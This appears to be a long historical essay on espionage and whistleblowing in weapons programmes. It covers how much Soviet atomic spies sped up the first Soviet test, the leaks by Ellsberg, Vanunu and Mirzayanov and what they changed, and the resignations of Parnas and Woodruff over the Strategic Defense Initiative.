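Gordin's doubt comes from how Soviet scientists used the plans. Khariton told Higgins that they had to repeat all the American calculations in case the documents were disinformation. Wellerstein thinks this makes the time saved very hard to quantify. But checking a design is normally faster than inventing one, because the checkers can skip the ideas that failed. Even Gordin accepts that the spies spared the Soviets much uncertainty, which mattered to scientists who feared for their lives if the first test failed.

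Five years seems too long, because it would put the first Soviet test in 1954, and the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of its own design in 1951. By then it was also producing highly enriched uranium, which would have allowed a simpler kind of bomb. This argument is only suggestive, because the experience of copying the American bomb presumably helped with the 1951 design.

### Uranium and the critical path

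A bomb test requires both a finished design and enough plutonium, so its date depends on whichever is ready last. Suppose the plutonium would have been ready in August 1949 with or without the spies. If Soviet physicists would have finished their own design by then, the stolen plans saved no time. If they would have needed until August 1951, the plans saved two years. Now suppose the spies also sped up plutonium production by six months. The total saving would then be six months in the first case and still two years in the second, because the design would have been finished after the plutonium even without that speedup.

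Plutonium was probably the later of the two. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947, and the project ran into serious trouble with its plutonium reactors. Khariton suggested that a shortage of plutonium left the Soviet Union with no bombs between its first test and its second, two years later. He and his colleagues had also been working on their own design in 1945 and were reluctant to drop it for the American one, and they would have had four years to finish it.

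The plutonium shortage stemmed from a shortage of uranium. When Stalin ordered the crash programme in August 1945, his officials did not know where the ore would come from. Lack of uranium had already limited the kinds of reactor Soviet physicists could try, according to The New York Review of Books. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Khariton and another physicist searched occupied Germany and found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in starting the first experimental reactor. Prospectors found large deposits in eastern Germany in 1946. In 1951, according to official figures cited by Holloway, more than 600,000 people worked on the atomic project, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

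Fuchs told his interrogators that he had given the Soviets little that would speed up plutonium production. If so, his reports could bring the first Soviet test forward only as far as the supply of plutonium allowed. But the scarcity of uranium made the stolen design more valuable, because the Soviets could make plutonium from their poor ore more easily than they could separate enough enriched uranium, and the spies had given them the design of a plutonium bomb that worked. This evidence best fits a gain of one or two years, though a few months or three years is also possible.

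Dividing the credit between the spies is even harder, because each could partly substitute for the other. Moscow would still have had Fuchs's fuller reports if Hall had kept quiet. Losing Fuchs would have left it with Hall's outline and scraps from less well-placed agents. Hall on his own probably saved far less time than the two did together. He may have helped most by making Fuchs credible, since Beria distrusted his own agents and the two men's independent accounts agreed.

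### Did the Soviet bomb restrain Washington or embolden Stalin?

Hall suggested in the 1990s that the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s if the Soviet Union had not had its own. The Nation's article similarly argues that the early Soviet test thwarted American plans, since declassified, for a pre-emptive attack on the Soviet Union with the hundreds of weapons expected by 1951.

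However, military staffs plan for wars that their governments never intend to start, and the United States did not attack during the four years when it alone had the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists observed in 1994 that some of the spies may have acted to prevent a Western preventive war, but that the West turned out to have little interest in one. Such an attack might also have failed. Holloway mentions a Russian study which concluded that even the thousand or so bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won it a war against the Soviet Union.

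If Khariton was right about the plutonium shortage, the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to retaliate with when the Korean War began in June 1950. American leaders did not know that, so the test could still have made them cautious. To show that it did, historians would need not just the plans but records of officials rejecting an attack because they feared Soviet bombs.

The case that the bomb emboldened Stalin depends mainly on Korea. Before the Soviet test, he had refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but he agreed to one in early 1950, about five months after the test. John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Vassiliev argue in *Spies* (2009) that he did so partly because he expected Soviet nuclear weapons to keep the Americans out. If Fuchs sped up the Soviet bomb by even one year, the minimum he claimed, then without his help Stalin would not yet have had a tested bomb when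 he made that decision.

But much else had changed. American combat troops left South Korea in the summer of 1949, and the communists won the civil war in China that October. The Soviet leadership again rejected a North Korean attack on the South in late September 1949, almost four weeks after the test, which suggests that the bomb alone did not persuade Stalin to approve one. He had also taken risks before he had the bomb, such as blockading West Berlin in 1948, and Holloway thinks he deliberately showed that the American monopoly did not frighten him.

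If there is an 80% chance that the spies saved more than five months, and a 25% chance that Stalin would have refused the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung if the Soviet Union had not yet had a bomb, then there is a 20% chance that the Korean War depended on the spies. The first figure is defensible. The second is a guess, and because Stalin seldom recorded his reasons, an estimate of 5% or 60% could not be proved wrong. The two effects could also both be real, with the bomb making Stalin bolder in 1950 and the Americans more careful for decades afterwards. Nobody knows how to weigh the Korean War against a larger war that this caution may have prevented.

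The first Soviet atomic test probably brought forward both the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb programmes. President Truman announced in January 1950, five months after the test, that the United States would develop the weapon. Soviet physicists had recommended building one the previous summer, but Beria did nothing until he heard of Truman's announcement. Stalin signed the orders within a month. Hall had wrongly expected a nuclear stand-off to lead to a ban, as had happened with chemical weapons.

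### Prison for Fuchs, freedom for Hall

The US Army had been trying to decode Soviet intelligence messages since 1943, in a programme later known as Venona. By September 1949 the decrypts pointed to Fuchs. William Skardon, an interrogator from the British security service MI5, let him believe he could keep his job if he admitted what he had done, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950. His trial lasted less than ninety minutes. He was sentenced to the maximum of fourteen years in prison and served nine before moving to East Germany, where he became deputy director of a nuclear research institute.

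Fuchs's confession helped the FBI find Gold, who led them to David Greenglass, a machinist who had spied at Los Alamos. Greenglass led them to his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius, whom the United States executed in 1953. The Fuchs case also ended plans for a closely integrated atomic programme with Britain and Canada.

Venona exposed Hall too. FBI agents questioned him and Sax for three hours in March 1951, but neither confessed and prosecutors never charged them. Officials later said that the decrypts were their only evidence, that a court might have rejected them as hearsay, and that using them would have revealed the codebreaking. The Nation's article disputes this explanation because the Soviets already knew about the codebreaking from a spy and the government had convicted the Rosenbergs without mentioning it. It proposes that the Air Force protected Hall because his brother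 Edward was one of its best missile engineers.

Edward Hall's rapid promotion after his own FBI interview fits the theory that the Air Force intervened, but no document shows it asking the FBI to stop investigating Theodore. The comparison with the Rosenbergs is also weaker than it seems, because Gold and Greenglass testified in that case. Wellerstein points out that Theodore had used other couriers, so Gold could say nothing about him. The lack of a witness is enough to explain why Theodore went free, though the Air Force may also have had some influence.

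Hall moved to Cambridge in 1962 and became a respected biophysicist. The public learned of his spying only in July 1995, more than fifty years after his trip to New York, when the US government released the Venona decrypts. He died in 1999.

### Fifteen hundred leaks

Manhattan Project security officers handled more than 1,500 wartime cases in which project information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to the official history described in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the leaks were careless talk, and the usual penalty for an employee was a reprimand and a warning. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided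 it was harmless.

All this security work caught none of the spies at Los Alamos, where officers had wrongly suspected Rotblat. People who gossip are much easier to find than spies because they do not cover their tracks. General Groves also wanted secrecy for other reasons, including hiding the project's cost from Congress. The number of leaks was a poor guide to the damage, because hundreds of indiscretions apparently did not affect the course of the project, while a few uncounted disclosures gave the Soviet Union the design of a working bomb.

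After the war, many scientists argued that the only real secret was that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had given it away. Wellerstein explains that the better-informed generals wanted secrecy to make the bomb slower and more expensive for a rival to build, and did not expect to keep it from other countries forever. If the spies did save the Soviet Union a year or two, the generals were right that there was information worth protecting.

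Secrecy kept Americans from debating their own weapons. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds, but the public could not read their report. Fuchs had sent Moscow an account of the American research the year before, so Soviet leaders knew more about it than American voters did. In the spring of 1950, weeks after Fuchs's arrest, the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had been Fuchs's superior at Los Alamos. The commission objected to technical passages, although the information in them was already public.

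The search for further spies deprived the United States of some of its own expertise. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 after officials accused him of communist ties. The government deported him five years later without having proved that he was a spy, and he went on to build missiles for China.

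## Ellsberg, Vanunu and Mirzayanov: telling the press

Daniel Ellsberg, Mordechai Vanunu and Vil Mirzayanov gave their secrets to newspapers because they wanted the public to know, whereas Fuchs and Hall had given theirs to one foreign government. Ellsberg, an American defence analyst, leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971. Vanunu, an Israeli technician, described his country's nuclear weapons plant in 1986. Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, revealed in 1991 and 1992 that his institute had developed new nerve agents. All three gave detailed, truthful accounts that later evidence supported. Yet Ellsberg's leak helped to force a president from office, Vanunu's did not change Israeli policy, and Mirzayanov's led to no change in the chemical weapons treaty for 27 years.

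### The Pentagon Papers

Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded mostly by the US Air Force, in the late 1950s and worked on plans for nuclear war. He supported the war in Vietnam when he moved to the Defense Department in 1964, but two years in the country convinced him that the United States could not win. He was one of 36 analysts assigned to the Pentagon Papers, the history he later leaked, which covered 1945 to early 1968. Its 7,000 pages showed that four administrations had deceived the public about the war. In August 1969 he listened to a young man who was ready to go to prison for resisting the draft, and asked himself what he could do to help end the war. He began photocopying the Pentagon Papers about a month later.

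Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Pentagon Papers* recounts that Ellsberg first asked several antiwar senators to put the study into the Congressional Record or hold hearings on it, and none did. In March 1971 he took it to a reporter at The New York Times, which began publishing on 13 June.

The papers had little direct effect on the war. American troops had been leaving Vietnam for almost two years when the papers were published. A poll taken a month earlier found that 71% of Americans thought the war a mistake and 58% thought it immoral, according to The Conversation's *How Richard Nixon's obsession with Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers* (2021), an essay by a historian at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The defence secretary appeared on television the day the story broke, and nobody asked him about it. President Nixon was not very worried either. The study ended before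 he took office, so he saw it as a quarrel among Democrats.

Nixon changed his mind when Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, warned that more leaks might follow. Nixon feared that Ellsberg had documents proving that Nixon had secretly bombed Cambodia or had tried to sabotage peace talks before the 1968 election. Ellsberg had no such documents. The federal government obtained court orders to stop newspapers from publishing the study, which it had never done before. Nineteen papers printed parts of it anyway, and within about two weeks the Supreme Court ruled in favour of the press.

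Prosecutors charged Ellsberg with a dozen felonies carrying up to 115 years in prison. Nixon approved a secret unit to stop leaks, nicknamed the Plumbers. In September 1971 its men burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, looking for material to discredit Ellsberg, and found nothing useful. Nine months later, the two former intelligence agents who had overseen that burglary organised the break-ins at the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building.

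In late April 1973, while Ellsberg was still on trial, a Watergate prosecutor submitted a memo revealing the burglary, according to the documentary series POV. It then emerged that one of Nixon's top aides had offered the judge the job of FBI director during the trial, and that the FBI had illegally recorded Ellsberg's conversations. The judge dismissed the case in May. Nixon resigned in August 1974.

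### What Nixon's reaction changed

*The Conversation*'s essay argues that the attacks on Ellsberg led directly to Nixon's downfall. Nixon's aides formed the unit because of the leak, and the same men ran both burglaries. Nixon paid them hush money to hide the crimes against Ellsberg as much as the Watergate break-in. The point about the money is the most persuasive, because the cover-up ended Nixon's presidency. But 1972 was an election year, and his staff might have found other people to spy on the Democrats. The leak very probably contributed to Nixon's fall, though nobody can show that he would have survived without it.

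The scandal over the Plumbers came too late to bring American troops home from Vietnam. The United States signed the Paris peace accords in January 1973, and its last troops left on 29 March, four weeks before the judge learned of the burglary. But the scandal may have prevented a new bombing campaign. The historian Larry Berman argued in a 2001 book that Nixon meant to resume bombing if the South Vietnamese government was in danger, and that Watergate weakened his resolve. In June 1973 Congress voted to ban further military activity in the region, and Nixon was too weak to veto the ban. Congress was also tired of the war, so it might have voted the same way against a stronger president.

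The Afghanistan Papers, which The Washington Post published in 2019, give some idea of what happens when a government stays calm after a disclosure. In them, American officials privately admitted their pessimism about a war they had publicly called a success, but the story soon faded. The comparison is imperfect because the newspaper obtained the papers through the courts, so there was no leaker to pursue.

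Ellsberg could not have planned any of this. He expected the facts to move Congress and the public, but instead they frightened Nixon into committing crimes. Treating his case as evidence that leaking works assumes that other targets will make the same mistake.

### The papers that Ellsberg lost

Besides the Pentagon Papers, Ellsberg had copied at least as many pages about nuclear war, including his own notes and studies of how the United States planned to fight one. After Ellsberg's death, Wellerstein wrote on his blog, Restricted Data, that Ellsberg saw nuclear war planning as the truly dangerous secret and meant the Pentagon Papers to be only a "first taste". With the Vietnam War still going on, Ellsberg made what he called a "tactical judgment" to release the Pentagon Papers first, according to the science magazine Undark.

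Ellsberg's brother Harry hid the nuclear papers in a compost heap, then, fearing an FBI search, moved them to the town dump at Hastings-on-Hudson, New York. That summer a tropical storm caused the slope where he had hidden them to collapse. The brothers never found the papers, and Ellsberg said nothing in public about them for 45 years, according to the Concord Monitor.

Ellsberg finally told the story in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). Graff (2018) points out in *Daniel Ellsberg's Doomsday Machine* that the book describes the system from memory instead of leaking new documents. Ellsberg told the broadcaster RNZ that the plans he had seen "essentially exist today", and that carrying them out would have killed 99% of humanity. Without the documents, though, readers had to take much of this on trust, and officials could dismiss it as half a century out of date.

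The nuclear papers might have achieved little in 1971 as well. Senators who would not release the history of an unpopular war would probably have been even more nervous about releasing plans for a future one, and publication might have helped Soviet planners. But voters had no other way to learn what their government was prepared to do, and because the papers were lost, nobody found out how voters would have responded.

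Ellsberg came to regret his silence. According to the Arms Control Association, he urges people in his book who hold similar information today to reveal it rather than wait as he did. His experience is good evidence that delay is risky, since he held back the material he thought most important and then lost it, but it is weaker evidence that disclosure would have worked.

### Vanunu and the bomb everyone suspected

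Vanunu was born in Morocco in 1954 and moved to Israel as a child. For nine years he worked at the nuclear research centre near Dimona, in a secret underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. He lost the job in late 1985, apparently because his superiors suspected him of sympathy for the Palestinians. By then he had taken 57 photographs inside the plant. In January 1986 he left Israel with his films and notes and travelled to Australia, where he told his story to Peter Hounam, a reporter for The Sunday Times of London.

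The newspaper had good reason to be careful, having fallen for forged diaries of Adolf Hitler three years earlier. According to Wilson (2012), in *British journalism's greatest ever scoops*, Hounam questioned Vanunu for 12 days before flying him to London, and the paper then spent some weeks checking his account with nuclear scientists. One of them, Theodore Taylor, had designed American bombs and run the Pentagon's atomic test programme. He studied the photographs and a transcript of the interviews and said there could no longer be any doubt that Israel had nuclear weapons. The Sunday Times' *Revealed* reported that the scientists calculated Israel had built between 100 and 200 weapons, ten times the previous estimate.

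The photographs could prove what the plant did, but the number of weapons was inferred from how much plutonium Vanunu said it produced. More recent outside estimates are nearer 90 weapons. The checking showed that the programme was real and large, even if the total was too high.

The delay also exposed Vanunu to danger. Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, an account from the Sunday Times's side, describes how he grew irritated and began walking around London alone. In Leicester Square he met a woman who said she was an American tourist called Cindy. She worked for Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which was under orders to do nothing in London that might upset relations with the British government. She suggested a holiday in Italy, and they flew to Rome on 30 September. Israeli agents seized him there and took him to Israel. The newspaper published its story on 5 October.

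An Israeli court tried Vanunu in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent about the first 12 years in solitary confinement, according to Arms Control Wonk (2004), a blog on nuclear policy. Rotblat praised him as a sincere whistleblower.

Vanunu's lawyer told the court that Vanunu had disclosed nothing new and had wanted to start a debate about nuclear weapons in Israel. The debate never amounted to much, partly because most Israelis already believed their country had the bomb. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cites a poll from ten years earlier in which 62% of Israelis were convinced that their country had the bomb and 77% thought it should have one. Most voters had little reason to be angry when a newspaper confirmed it. The main news was the size of the arsenal, which mattered more to foreign analysts than to the people Vanunu hoped to reach.

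Vanunu's leak did not change Israel's policy of refusing to confirm or deny that it had nuclear weapons. This was clear within weeks of publication, when the government stayed silent, and the policy remains in place forty years later. The leak may even have suited this policy. It gave Israel's enemies credible evidence of a large arsenal, which could help to deter them, while Israel avoided the diplomatic damage of announcing it.

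### Mirzayanov and the treaty's lists

Mirzayanov had headed the counterintelligence department at the Moscow institute that led Soviet research on chemical weapons. In 1971 the Soviet leadership ordered a new generation of nerve agents, later known as novichoks. *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, 2019) describes a second order in 1983, for versions that could evade inspections under any future treaty. In 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country had stopped making chemical weapons, but in April 1991 he secretly gave a state prize to the leaders of the novichok work. Soviet officials were also hiding a biological weapons programme from treaty partners in those years.

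Mirzayanov later told the writer David Wise it had occurred to him that he was "engaged in a criminal enterprise". He first wrote about the work in October 1991 in *Kuranty*, a Moscow newspaper. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a fuller article in *Moscow News*. The two men also gave the story to *The Baltimore Sun*, whose reporter recalled in *The New Zealand Herald* that they hoped publicity in the West would give them some protection.

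Security agents arrested both men on 22 October 1992. Fyodorov was free after a day and Mirzayanov after 11, but prosecutors charged Mirzayanov with revealing state secrets. Chemical weapons were not on the official list of secrets until March 1993, when the prime minister signed a secret decree that added them retroactively. *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* reports that Joshua Lederberg, president of the New York Academy of Sciences, urged Russia to drop the case because otherwise people would have to conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth. Mirzayanov went back to prison in early 1994 for refusing to attend his closed trial. On 11 March, after protests from Western scientists, politicians and human rights groups, the chief prosecutor dropped all charges.

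The protests helped Mirzayanov much more than they helped the ban on chemical weapons. Wise called the result promising but warned that Russia's intentions were still unknown, in an article that Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan read into the Congressional Record (Moynihan 1994, *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*). In talks with the United States that year, Russian officials admitted having researched the agents but maintained that they had to declare only stockpiled weapons, not small amounts made for testing.

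Governments had meanwhile finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so novichoks were always illegal under it. But it also lists particular chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection, and novichoks were not listed. Leitenberg says the negotiators had settled the lists by the end of 1991 and the full text by September 1992. He dates the first information about the agents to October 1992, when nobody wanted to reopen the talks. However, McLeish, in *The Skripal case*, traces public knowledge back to Mirzayanov's *Kuranty* article of October 1991. The lists were still open then, so this first warning could have influenced them, but it appeared in a local newspaper and the negotiators did not act on it. His second warning got the world's attention just after the text was complete.

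The treaty came into force in 1997. During the US debate over ratifying it that year, American newspapers reported the existence of the new agents, and opponents used Russian weapons work as an argument against joining. The leak thus helped people who wanted no treaty at all. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, did not pursue the matter. Its scientific advisers reported before a review conference in 2013, two decades after Mirzayanov went to prison, that they had "insufficient information to comment on the existence or properties" of novichoks.

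On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a novichok in the English city of Salisbury. They survived, but in July the same poison killed Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The subject reached the OPCW's agenda only then, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022). In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed adding the agents to the lists. Russia objected and proposed its own additions, then dropped the most disputed of them. In November 2019 the member states adopted both proposals by consensus, the first change to the lists since the treaty began.

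Mirzayanov deserves only a small part of the credit for this. British scientists identified the poison, and laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed their result. Russia itself had told the American government about the programme in 1994. After a killing in an English town, governments would probably have wanted the agents listed even if he had never spoken. He still made it easier for outsiders to judge the British accusation, because they could compare it with what a Russian insider had been saying since the early 1990s. He may also have prompted the American questions in 1994. A Senate report that September cited "the accusations of dissident scientists" among its reasons for doubting Russia's declarations.

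The amendment also had limited success. Countries must now declare any work on the listed agents and allow inspections. But in August 2020, two months after the amendment took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was not on the lists. The British government said in 2018 that Russia had made and stored small quantities of novichoks within the previous decade, so the leak had evidently not ended the programme. Leitenberg told CBRNe World's *The Unravelling of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) that Russia has "complete disregard" for the treaty, and violations sometimes bring no serious consequences.

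### Who had to respond

Near and Miceli's point that whistleblowers depend on someone else's authority explains these results better than the quality of the evidence does. A newspaper story reaches everyone with the power to act, but it seldom obliges any of them to do so. Vanunu had photographs, and experts had checked his account, yet he changed the least.

The senators who turned Ellsberg away were free to ignore him, and so was Nixon, because no official had a duty to act on the lies recorded in the Pentagon Papers. But the burglary affected a criminal trial, so once the judge had the evidence, he had to rule on whether the trial could go on. The leak did its greatest damage to Nixon through that court, which was not considering whether the war was right.

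The Israeli court that tried Vanunu had to decide only whether he had broken the law by talking. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so international inspectors had no right to examine Dimona. The United States could have applied pressure, but it had quietly tolerated the Israeli programme since 1969. A government's overreaction helps a leaker's cause only if some independent body can punish it. Israel's reaction was arguably more extreme than Nixon's, since its agents abducted Vanunu from a foreign capital, but no court or parliament punished the government for it.

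Mirzayanov's case shows most clearly how much a duty to respond matters. When he went to the press in 1992, the OPCW did not exist. It existed from 1997, but its procedure for changing the lists required a formal proposal from a member state, not a newspaper report, and for two decades no state made one. Several countries called for a change in April 2018, apparently without realising that they had to file the request themselves. Three of them did so that October, 26 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure. The director-general then had to evaluate the proposal and the executive council had to decide on it. After Russia objected, the full conference had to take it up. The process ended 13 months after the three states filed.

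Later whistleblower laws are meant to create such a duty by naming an official body to receive reports. None of the three men had one that would act, and two of them were imprisoned for going to the press. Ellsberg might have been imprisoned too if the burglary meant to discredit him had not been discovered.

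## David Parnas and Roy Woodruff: resigning over missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars". Its planners wanted weapons in orbit and on the ground to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. David Parnas, a software engineer, left one of the programme's advisory panels in June 1985 because he thought nobody could write software for it that anyone would have reason to trust. Four months later Roy Woodruff gave up a senior post at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California because he could not correct what he saw as exaggerated claims about a laser. Unlike Ellsberg or Vanunu, neither man took secrets to the press. They gave expert opinions about what would work, and other experts disagreed.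 The United States never built the shield, but more because the Cold War ended than because of either resignation.

### Why Parnas did not trust the software

Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, had worked on software for Navy aircraft and had no general objection to weapons research. The Pentagon office that ran SDI paid him $1,000 a day to serve on a ten-member panel studying the computing needed to manage a battle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. He told The New York Times (1985) that he reached his conclusion after the panel's first meeting. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. The essays were published in full that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

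Parnas first explained why ordinary software fails. In most older kinds of engineering, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test a few cases and infer a good deal about those in between. In a program, changing one digit can completely change the behaviour. If a program depends on 50 independent yes-or-no conditions, there are about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, and checking a million a second would take almost 36 years. Programmers therefore release software with errors, and it becomes reliable only as users find the errors and programmers fix them. As examples, Parnas mentioned programmers who flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

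He then explained why missile defence would not allow this:

1. The software would have to recognise warheads and tell them apart from decoys. Programmers would have to assume what both looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack.
2. The attack would also destroy some of the sensors, computers and weapons, and nobody could predict which. Existing methods of coping with breakdowns worked only when failures were rare, independent and familiar.
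3. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a war.
4. The war would be over in an hour or so, which was too short a time to find and correct an error.

Parnas concluded that people would never be able to believe "with any confidence" that they had succeeded. In his view, the software might work, but nobody could know beforehand that it would.

Parnas also rejected the proposed remedies. He argued that better programming methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and depended on experience with similar systems, which did not exist. The artificial intelligence of the time often used rules of thumb collected from human experts, but he doubted that any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. The mathematical proofs of correctness he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines. John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, objected in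 *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is a fair answer to the point about length, but better proof tools would not remove Parnas's second objection. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and he thought nobody could write a trustworthy specification for an attack the enemy would design.

### The reply from the members who stayed

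The rest of the panel reported in December 1985. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that technology available within several years could produce the software. But the group also agreed with parts of Parnas's case. It called battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem" and criticised contractors for treating it as an afterthought costing less than 5% of the total. It also conceded that the system could never be tested at full scale short of war.

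The panel recommended replacing the single, tightly coordinated system with groups of satellites that could fight largely on their own. It found that tight coordination, which for example stops two weapons from shooting at the same target, improved performance by only about 20% in some cases and made the system much harder to test. With looser links, engineers could test a few parts and infer how the whole would perform. The armed forces already judged their nuclear missiles this way, by counting how many test flights hit the target.

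That inference depends on the groups failing independently. Suppose there are 100 groups and each has an 80% chance of working. If their failures are independent, between 70 and 90 of them will almost certainly work. But if they all share a flaw, and the enemy has a 20% chance of triggering it, there is a 20% chance that none will work. Tests of one group at a time would show the same average success rate in both cases. The panel recommended a mixture of designs so that one error would not recur everywhere. This protects well against programming mistakes but less well against an unforeseen decoy, because all the designers might make the same wrong assumption.

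Parnas and the panel were also judging different systems. Parnas took literally Reagan's stated goal of making missiles obsolete, whereas the panel expected early versions only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. A defence that let some missiles through might still do that. In *Star Wars Software*, panel members Cohen and Seitz (1986) complained that Parnas was pursuing "his own crusade" instead of responding to their report.

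Parnas had pointed out that everyone on the panel stood to profit if the programme continued. Giving up his own fee made his warning more credible, but his essays probably mattered more, because other computer scientists could check the reasoning without access to secrets. Richard Ruquist resigned from a full-time job at a major SDI contractor in February 1987 and explained why in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars* (Ruquist, 1988), but he is much less well known.

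*Science* magazine wrote that July, as quoted in *Statement on SDI* (1985), that Parnas's resignation had "brought to light" a controversy among computer scientists. The dispute would probably have become public soon anyway. The month before he resigned, more than 700 scientists, including 54 Nobel laureates, had called for an end to the research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (1985). By December, Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* had also warned that reliable software might be impossible. Parnas may have influenced the panel too, since its members thank him in their report and discuss testing at length. But an official study almost two years earlier had already warned against leaving the software until last.

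### Woodruff and Teller's letters

Woodruff was the associate director at Livermore responsible for the X-ray laser, a device that would use a nuclear explosion to power X-ray beams aimed at missiles. Its most influential advocate was Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, who wrote directly to senior officials. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) later reconstructed the dispute in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988).

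In December 1983 Teller told Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a letter saying that many physics questions were still open. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it, arguing that Keyworth was a physicist himself and knew Teller was a "technical optimist".

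A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, about a far brighter version called Super-Excalibur, which then existed mainly in theory. He said one device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles came into its view. Woodruff drafted another correction, in which he rated the chance of ever building such a weapon as "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel said he had no problem with Woodruff's comments on the laser but objected to him discussing budgets with Nitze, and preferred him to make his points in person. Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours in February 1985 but left nothing in writing. He did not get to correct a similar letter to the national security adviser, or a briefing that Teller's colleague Lowell Wood gave to the director of the CIA in April.

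On 29 October 1985 Woodruff asked for reassignment. He later explained that staying in the post would have lent his credibility to Teller and Wood's claims. He moved to a small intelligence unit at the laboratory. He complained that Batzel downgraded him there and barred him from any work that would make him visible.

Woodruff resigned quietly, and he did not choose to make his dissent public. In April 1987 he filed a personnel grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory. Someone anonymously sent a copy to a member of a scientists' group that largely opposed SDI, and the group passed it to the press. The Los Angeles Times published *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) that October. Woodruff confirmed that the leaked copy was genuine but called its release "totally inappropriate". Within days, the leak led Representative George Brown to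 request a GAO investigation, which two years of internal dissent had not achieved.

### What the auditors checked

The GAO reported in June 1988 that Livermore's official statements, including Woodruff's, were similar to most of the statements he objected to. The most awkward evidence for Woodruff was a memo he had sent Keyworth and others three weeks after Teller's first letter, which described two of the same three measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". Livermore scientists the GAO interviewed disagreed about how accurate Teller and Wood had been.

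But the auditors took the laboratory's official statements as the standard and compared Teller's and Wood's with them, without trying to establish whose were correct. This method could not detect a mistake that everyone shared, and there was at least one, because some of the figures in Wood's CIA briefing came from nuclear test results that Livermore later found to be wrong. The auditors also did not search official records for anything like the claim about the desk-sized weapon. Batzel had told a House committee in February 1986 that no data supported that claim. Woodruff's successor, George Miller, said the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not.

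Woodruff was therefore probably right about the weapon, though his own memos had sometimes been nearly as optimistic as Teller's letters. The Energy Department's two investigators reported that the officials concerned did not feel misled. One investigator, John Foster, was a former director of Livermore. The other, George Dacey, accepted that Batzel had the right to keep Woodruff's objections out of writing but thought the record would have been more complete with them. In 1989 a congressman called on the GAO to retract its report, and the agency refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

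Members of Congress were already asking questions about the laser before Woodruff's grievance leaked. GAO (1986) had reviewed the Energy Department's answers to two representatives, many of whose questions came from press reports, especially one in November 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reported that the programme faced budget cuts by the summer of 1988. The publicity may have made those cuts easier, but the laser's technical problems would have been a reason for them anyway. The laser never became a weapon, and its developers lost the underground nuclear tests they depended on when the United States stopped testing in 1992.

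### The campus pledge

In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a pledge to refuse SDI funding. The text published by the American Physical Society commits signers "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". It argues that researchers who took part in SDI would lend their universities' names to a dubious programme just when it was seeking support in Congress. John Kogut, one of the organisers, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*) that slowing SDI's growth would give Congress time to reconsider and scrap it.

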